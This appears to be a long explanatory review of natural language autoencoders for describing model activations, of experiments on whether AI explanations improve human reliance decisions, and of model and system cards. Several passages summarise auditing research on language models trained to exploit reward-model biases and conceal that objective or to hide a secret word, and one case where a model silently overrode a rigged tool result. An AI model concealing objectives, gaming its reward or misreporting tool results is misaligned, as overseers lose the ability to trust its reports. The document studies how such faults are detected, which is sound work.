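The reconstructions were almost equally good, although hardly any of the second autoencoder's claims fitted the text. One likely reason is that the false summaries still tended to quote the last word correctly. In another run that used only each summary's final paragraph, which describes the last token, the autoencoder captured 67% of the variation. A few accurate words can apparently account for most of a reconstruction's quality, even when the rest of the description is invented.

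### How much of the text is invented

Lek and colleagues checked descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. A language model split each description into claims and compared each claim with the text that produced the activation. In a separate test, the language model was given only the description and had to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates.

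| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Real continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions contain information about the text, because guessing would find the right continuation only 10% of the time. But a person who believed every sentence would usually be wrong about the details. The first column may overstate the errors somewhat, because a statement could count as unsupported if it correctly described something the model had inferred but the text did not contain.

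Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder was more accurate. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. In an example from Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

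Readers can catch an error like that by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Those claims are the main reason people want the descriptions.

Training does not solve the problem of false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's autoencoders trained. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, made-up content and bad writing increased as the reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

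### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what it does. For example, a description might identify an activation by its occurrence with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and explain it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the identifying part. Replacing the explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words moved the rebuilt activation further from the original.

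This matters most for readers who know the method only from headlines. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to turn "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a suspicious one as proof of innocence.

Their argument is philosophical, but an experiment by Denamganaï points the same way. Each test started from a real conversation between a person and a chatbot. A language model wrote a short true account of it and several false ones that differed in one or two claims, much as "The user asks how to appeal against a stopped payment" differs from "The user asks how to apply for a payment". Another language model then ranked the accounts using either the autoencoder's descriptions or the transcript. Denamganaï scored the ranking as follows, where the baseline is the score with evidence from the wrong conversation:

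Gain = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The gain was 92% to 100% with the transcript, but with the descriptions it was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The descriptions worked much better when the task was only to pick the right conversation from unrelated ones, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

A tester with the transcript could tell what the conversation was about without a description. Denamganaï therefore also tested something the transcript could not show, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple statistical test could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

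Some evidence suggests that descriptions of a model's activations can capture causes of its output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a rhyme that fitted the edited description. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect an activation to an output, but argue that they do not show whether the activation is a plan, a belief or something else. The connection may still be enough for a tester who wants to change the output.

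### What longer training does to auditing tests

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal things that someone investigating a model for faults might want to know. They trained 12 autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, using four versions of the method, and had language models score the descriptions at different stages of training. Scores on every test improved sharply over the first 100 rounds, but results over the next 400 were mixed.

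| What the description should reveal | Result after the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model was trained not to say | Improved for most of the training |
| A concept that researchers had added to the activations | Improved for most of the training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | No clear improvement |
| The age group of a blog's author | No clear improvement |
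| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
| A plausible method behind an answer in mathematics | Declined |

The reconstruction improved throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the declines. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that improves the reconstruction more may displace information useful to an auditor. A description has limited space, and quoting the original text can help the reconstructor while revealing nothing new.

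They suggest that the activations in the hint test may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's statistical test is evidence against this, at least for the two models it covered, because it found the effect of a hint in activations whose descriptions left it out.

### Proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues changed the training reward. Under the usual loss, the reconstructor gives only one answer, so if a description fits several activations, its best answer is based on their average. Suppose an activation could point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions, but left and right cancel out when averaged, so it earns no more reward than an empty description.

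An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a copy of the original activation with random noise added, which the reconstructor has to remove. The word "horizontal" now helps, because the noisy copy may show that the direction is either right or up, and the description rules out up. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its descriptions help at different levels of noise.

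| Model described | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual training | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The writing also had fewer defects, and the descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. Even in the best case, about six in ten claims lacked support.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly, by having Claude Opus 4.8 check the descriptions. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy produced the phrase "likely university setting".

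The researchers then added the reward only for a final 50 rounds. Accuracy improved substantially and vagueness increased only slightly, but the descriptions became worse at revealing concepts that researchers had added to the activations. Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from more layers and from earlier tokens. Together, these changes improved most results, but not those for misleading hints or a blogger's age.

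Šekrst and Geld propose rules for presenting descriptions. Developers would put the part that identifies an activation in one field and the part that explains it in another. They would mark the explanation as a hypothesis until someone has altered the activation and observed the predicted change. They would also publish how often the descriptions make false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of how often the explanations are wrong, and require stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. These rules are untested, but they would give a manager some warning about which sentences nobody has checked.

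### Whether explanations help people find faults

The early evidence came from image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to depend on planted clues, such as a blurred background. They tested three kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, and found them ineffective at revealing a clue to someone who did not already know what to look for. The attributions could also point to a clue that the classifier was not using.

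In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou asked people to choose between models and to predict how a model would respond to altered images. Heatmaps did not significantly improve performance on either task, even when the researchers used an artificial heatmap designed to be simple and to point strongly to the answer. The heatmaps did help people describe the models more accurately, but this was evidently not enough to improve their choices or predictions.

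People did better in a 2025 exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, using tools that included descriptions of internal features, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not. Because the successful teams had several kinds of access, the result does not show how much the descriptions contributed. It also does not show whether non-specialists could use them, since the participants were specialists.

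The evidence from human testers on natural language autoencoders consists of case studies by Anthropic's own researchers. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

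In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method supported this.

In both cases, a description gave the researchers an idea they could check in other ways. But neither case included a comparison with people working without descriptions, and successes are more likely to appear in a paper than false leads. The researchers were also experts who knew how often the descriptions were wrong. A tester without that experience might believe an invented detail and spend days looking for its cause.

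### Tests with automated auditors

Controlled comparisons of natural language autoencoders have mostly used language models as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a model with the same hidden objective as in the 2025 exercise. This objective made the model do odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the underlying cause in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools.

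That is a clear improvement, although at least 85% of attempts still failed. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. It raised the success rate of auditors that could search all the training data, but did not help those that could search only the data from the first stage of training. A simple search of that first-stage data often found the documents that had taught the model about the scoring program's biases. The researchers had also chosen a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Descriptions from a later layer did not mention the cause, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

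In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied the method to the difference between a model's activations before and after retraining. For most of the models they tested, the descriptions revealed a word that the retrained model was concealing. This could help a developer who wants to know what a change has done, but a single planted word is easier to recognise than an unexpected fault.

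*Would this change your answer?* tested whether tools that read activations help with behaviour that arises by itself, unlike artificial faults such as hidden objectives and secret words. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number, and it misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled it. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

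The researchers collected many such experiments and asked other language models to read each transcript and predict whether a proposed change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a model that answers questions about activations, or a list of labelled internal features. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, and this held for predictors from three companies.

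The tools influenced the predictions and sometimes improved them, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when one caused the other, they explicitly said so only 0.6% of the time.

A description of a model's activations can also be unnecessary when a stronger model can read the same text. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B judged a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the writing, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B.

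Testers who can run a model can investigate a fault more directly by changing the prompt and observing what happens. The investigator found the problem with "max" and "min" this way. A complete investigation took 5 to 15 experiments, cost about one or two dollars, and required no access to the model's activations.

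## Knowing when to follow a model and when to overrule it

Few people who use a model at work can run experiments on it. A benefits official, for example, usually sees one referral at a time and has to accept or reject it. Developers often add explanations to help with this choice, and many experiments have tested whether the explanations improve people's decisions.

### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose an official decides 100 claims with help from a model that gets 80 of them right. Without the model, the official would correctly decide 60 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 that the model gets wrong. Always following the model gives 80 correct decisions, and ignoring it gives 70. Perfect reliance means choosing the right answer whenever the official or the model has it, which gives 90.

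The official's reliance affects the result in only 30 claims, where either the official or the model is right but not both. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two measures for such cases, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person rightly switches to the model's answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right
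- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person rightly keeps their own answer / cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong

| The official's behaviour | Rightly switches (of 20) | Rightly keeps own answer (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Always follows the model | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Chooses case by case, without explanations | 14 | 5 | 79 |
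| Chooses case by case, with explanations | 17 | 2 | 79 |
| Relies on the model perfectly | 20 | 10 | 90 |

In this invented example, explanations raise relative AI reliance from 70% to 85% and lower relative self-reliance from 50% to 20%, but the official makes the same number of correct decisions as before. Always following the model would still have produced more correct decisions.

To calculate either measure, researchers need to know what people would have answered before seeing the advice. Both measures ignore cases where the person and the model agree from the start, because people rarely change their minds in those cases. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on predicting which students would drop out of university, in which participants abandoned an answer the AI agreed with in only 0.68% of cases.

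The measures also rely on hindsight. It makes sense for an official who can't tell which referrals are wrong to follow a model that is right 80% of the time, yet every mistake that results counts as over-reliance. The measures also don't account for how serious different mistakes are, such as stopping an honest claimant's rent money or paying one fraudulent claim.

Researchers do not agree on what to call the different ways people rely on a model. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists three schemes for classifying the same behaviour. When a person replaces their own wrong answer with the model's correct one, this is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

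### Explanations and agreement

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a weakness in the early evidence for explanations. In one experiment, people trying to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time when they had an AI with explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is so much better than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it will improve their results.

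Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases that people and the AI found about equally hard. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of either beers or books, were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a US law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants, who learned the right answer after each case and earned bonuses for accuracy.

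Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, such as "62.7%", and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which also beat the AI alone. Adding highlighting to explain the answer gave a score of 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other tasks, too, adding explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing just the answer and confidence.

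The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes with books were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed them and become more suspicious.

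Later experiments mostly show the same tendency to agree with the AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to the right answer more often when explanations included examples than when they were based on features alone (99% confidence interval 0.3% to 32.9%). But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own right answer than people who saw no explanation (95% interval 1.0% to 24.6%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance without a meaningful gain in accuracy. Fewer participants beat the AI's accuracy when the explanations were persuasive.

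*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Participants overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The gain came from accepting more advice, most of which was right, and participants did not become measurably better at telling right advice from wrong.

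### What the pooled studies compare

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, seem to conflict on whether AI assistance works, largely because they compare it with different things. Most report their results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of results within a group), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation.

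*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had an AI's predictions and explanations with people who had only the predictions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people using AI with people working alone, and also with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a project on generative AI by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and read the studies and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers.

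| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations against AI without them | No effect found |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against people alone | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
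| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against the better of the two alone | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually helps people, but people and AI together usually do worse than whichever does better alone. The last result in the table is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments on generative AI also tested the AI by itself.

Only the comparison by Schemmer and colleagues, between AI with explanations and AI without them, isolates the effect of explanations. A supplier who wants to show that explanations work can compare explained AI with no AI and will probably find a benefit, but that benefit could come from the predictions alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) made both comparisons in one experiment. People tended to do better with an AI's predictions than without them, but explaining the predictions brought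 no specific further benefit.

The two larger meta-analyses also compared experiments with and without AI explanations. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference in how much the AI helped. In the 2026 analysis, the gain over people working alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it comes from comparing different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and models. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a lead for future research. Explanations that simply made people follow an AI more often would produce the same pattern if the AI was better at the task than they were.

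### Questioning a model in conversation

One explanation can't answer every question, so some developers let people ask for the information they want. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then decided again after seeing the prediction of an AI that was 70% accurate.

One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP attributions and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat. In the first chat, people chose questions from a menu. The second also steered them back to the inputs they had used for their own first decision. The third used GPT-4 and let people type freely.

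| Help besides the prediction | Rightly switched | Rightly kept own answer | Correct decisions | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Menu chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Menu chat about the person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Only the menu chat made people significantly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one. The five groups did not differ significantly in how many decisions they got right, and all of them did worse than the AI alone. People who chatted with GPT-4 took almost three times as long as people who saw only the prediction, and were about as accurate.

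He and colleagues also asked participants which three inputs mattered most and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group did worse than the other groups with explanations. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the menu chats. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something after exploring it. The results fit this idea, but the experiment did not test it directly.

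The percentages for keeping one's own answer are imprecise because each person saw about three wrong predictions and may have disagreed with only one. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. Still, the drop from 57% to 11% is large and gives an agency good reason to test a chat assistant before installing one.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

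Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked. These details are given as reasons to believe the answer, and they may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of such details in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta.

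Theta was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer without help, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were correct. The last column applies the same rates to a model that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

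| Theta's answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, Theta right 50% of the time | Overall, if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. In the experiment, sources alone gave the best overall result. With a more accurate model, adding explanations to the sources would help overall because people would reject fewer right answers, but they would also catch fewer of the remaining mistakes. A company that answers routine questions might accept that tradeoff, but a hospital might not.

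Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to look, so differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that chatbots provide.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. Only three questions produced such contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. Still, the result suggests that editing contradictions out of an explanation could remove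 a useful warning that the answer is wrong.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), offer a more hopeful account. They argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort. People skip the checking when it costs them more than they expect to gain, and explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking cheaper. A simple way to express the argument is that checking pays if:

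Chance the model is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose one referral in five is wrong, a call to the employer reveals nine out of ten of these mistakes, and each missed mistake creates 50 minutes of work for the official later. A call then saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 minutes on average. If the call takes 20 minutes, an official who considers only their own time will not make it. Learning that the employment gap counted heavily does not change this calculation, but a link to the employer's payroll record might, because it could cut the check to two minutes. The official may also overlook the harm to the claimant, which is a reason for the agency to reward careful checking.

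Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with a simulated AI that helped people solve mazes. Mazes suit the argument because anyone can check a proposed route by following it to the exit. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, note one limit to the findings: on hard mazes, there was no evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking responded differently to the explanations.

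Some of the better results with experts fit this account. The factory inspectors mentioned earlier could look for a missing component in the area the heatmap highlighted, and Kim and colleagues' participants could compare Theta's answer with a web page. In both cases the explanation led to evidence outside the model, and the reader knew enough to judge it. Attributions for a loan application describe the model's calculation, but a reader can understand them fully without learning whether the applicant will repay.

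Knowing the subject also helps people decide when to overrule a model. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The meta-analysis illustrates this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on descriptions of an AI's behaviour. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

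Explanations can improve decisions for reasons other than making the AI's predictions easier to check. Cau and Spano had 288 people judge loan applications with different kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would reverse the AI's prediction, improved accuracy, but feature attributions did not. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand, yet used less mental effort with them when the AI was right. They also followed correct predictions more often, so some of the improvement may have come from agreeing with the AI more.

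In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take the more radical position that experts should verify models' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of adding explanations afterwards to win users' trust. Such tests would help an agency choose a model, but an official would still need some way to tell which of today's referrals are wrong.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

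Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. The simplest is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the model's. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which three such designs, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reviews earlier work and reports that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

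Asking officials for their own answer before they see the model's takes little effort, and it gives the agency a record of how often the model changes their minds. But it does not solve the problem alone. A study by He and colleagues asked all participants for an answer first, and explanations still led people to abandon right answers.

It also does not ensure that people read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of participants who passed an ordinary attention test missed it. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, half of the final decisions took less than six seconds.

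These participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, and those who decided quickly did no worse, so they were not simply careless. They could often do the task without studying the explanation. This result should worry an agency that relies on officials to find discrimination or faulty data by reading explanations, because a wrong referral may look reasonable at a glance.

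### Showing the other side, or the uncertainty

Another remedy is to present evidence against the model's answer as well as for it. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting support for the two most likely answers. They also tried an adaptive version, which highlighted support for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with uncertain answers, but neither version significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone.

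As with behaviour descriptions, people may have doubted an answer without knowing a better one. The adaptive version also gave no warning when the AI was confident and wrong. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the chat that returned to people's own reasons used the same idea of weighing evidence for and against. It did not significantly improve on the plain menu chat. Showing both sides gives people more to read, so an agency would need better results than these to justify it.

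Showing a confidence figure takes less of the reader's time. It helps only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's figures before using them. Cau and Spano found that high confidence made people rely on the AI more and think less hard. An overconfident model would therefore lead people into mistakes when they were least alert.

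The evidence that showing an AI's confidence improves decisions is also weaker than it looks. The good results in Bansal and colleagues' main experiment came from showing the AI's answer and its confidence together, and no group saw the answer alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, results were not significantly better in studies that showed confidence than in studies that didn't.

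### Adjusting explanations to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, suggest giving people different help depending on how much they currently trust the model. They tested this on lay people answering school science questions and on doctors making diagnoses from descriptions of patients. Each participant worked through 30 cases. In each case, they answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

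Doctors' trust in the AI after one case predicted whether they followed its advice in the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then gave some participants an explanation supporting the AI's answer, but only when their trust was 4 or lower. Others saw reasons the answer might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

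| Help | Change in mistaken reliance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% | Rose by 10% to 19% |
| Reasons for doubt at high trust | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% | Rose by 8% to 20% |

These figures cover only cases where trust was low or high and the person had first disagreed with the AI, so the improvement across all decisions was smaller. Always showing supporting explanations did not bring similar gains and made the doctors less accurate. Misleading explanations influenced them despite their medical knowledge.

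The supporting explanations came with a compulsory 15-second wait, which may explain part of their benefit. In a separate test with the science questions, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message that "the AI is thinking", which was untrue because the AI was doing no extra thinking, did not help.

Adjusting explanations to how much a person trusts the model has produced some of the most promising results, but it would be difficult to do in a benefits office. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer people's trust from their behaviour, so the software would have to keep asking officials how much they trust the model. Their participants learned the right answer after every case, whereas an official may wait months for an appeal to reveal a mistake. And if officials distrust a model because it is bad,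 a program that responds with more arguments for following the model will make their decisions worse.

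## Cards and reports for people who decide about a model

While a benefits official decides about one claim at a time, the agency's manager decides about the whole model, perhaps only once, and has to rely mainly on documents from the supplier.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish a page or two with each trained model and to break down its test results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. A card for the fraud classifier might give the false alarm rate for seasonal workers, for women, and for women who do seasonal work.

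The early cards described models built for a single task. Google's *Model Cards*, a page on how the company's format has changed since 2018, mentions models that detect faces or predict their three-dimensional shape. Google has since adapted the format for models that generate text and images. A face detector has few intended uses, so a page can cover them, but people can ask a language model to do almost anything. Companies therefore began to publish system cards, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4 in 2023. A system card covers a model and the safeguards around it, such as filters, and often reports tests of dangerous abilities.

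Developers often leave parts of a card empty. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, cite a study of cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In that study, developers tended to fill in the training details and neglect the sections on evaluation and environmental impact. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, found that documentation includes too much about performance and too little about risk.

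Researchers used 240 popular projects to compile a list of 217 items that documentation could include. Their scoring system weights each item partly by how often existing projects report it, so an item that nearly every developer leaves out may receive little weight.

### Half a million words and a trading card

In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models within about a week. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for such models, along with supporting pages and evaluation reports, and counted about 476,000 words. An adult reading at a typical speed of 240 words a minute would need 33 hours to read them.

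The post also gives an average of 30,700 words for a system card, but 476,000 words across 22 documents is an average of about 21,600. The higher figure may cover only the system cards, while the 22 documents also include shorter model cards. If there were 15 system cards, the most that the total allows, the other seven documents would average about 2,200 words. That is a plausible length for a model card, but this explanation is a guess. A system card of 30,700 words would take more than two hours to read.

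Someone who read every model card would still struggle to compare the models. Campsie and colleagues found that companies run different tests, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Some companies devote most of a card to abilities and others to safety. On several familiar benchmarks, the best models all score near the maximum.

Campsie and colleagues then tried to fit the most useful parts of this material onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has 28 cards. GPT-6 Astra's system card is about 28,000 words long, while its trading card has a picture, a capability score of 99, the labels "reasoning", "mathematics" and "agentic", some benchmark results, and a short description. The description mentions as a weakness that Astra's "business-process tests still leave substantial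 work unfinished".

A manager who wants to automate a business process would need to know what Astra left unfinished, and how often. The entry for ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, gives a score of 99.9 but not the reasoning effort or tools used to get it. Campsie and colleagues had named these conditions as a reason that scores are hard to compare. Putting two trading cards side by side therefore makes the models look easier to compare than they are. The set may work better as an index to the long documents, and the website encourages people to look for gaps in the companies' reporting. The project tested whether the material would fit on a card, which is easier than showing that cards help people choose better models.

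### An experiment with cards and full reports

An impact assessment is a report on the benefits and harms that a particular use of AI could have. Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page version, or card. In three focus groups, 12 people listed what they would want from such a card and sketched their own.

The top of the finished card gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. The middle lists the system's benefits, its risks and the measures against those risks. It also has a grid showing each kind of data the system collects and how well the model that uses it performs. The bottom has any certificates and contact details for complaints.

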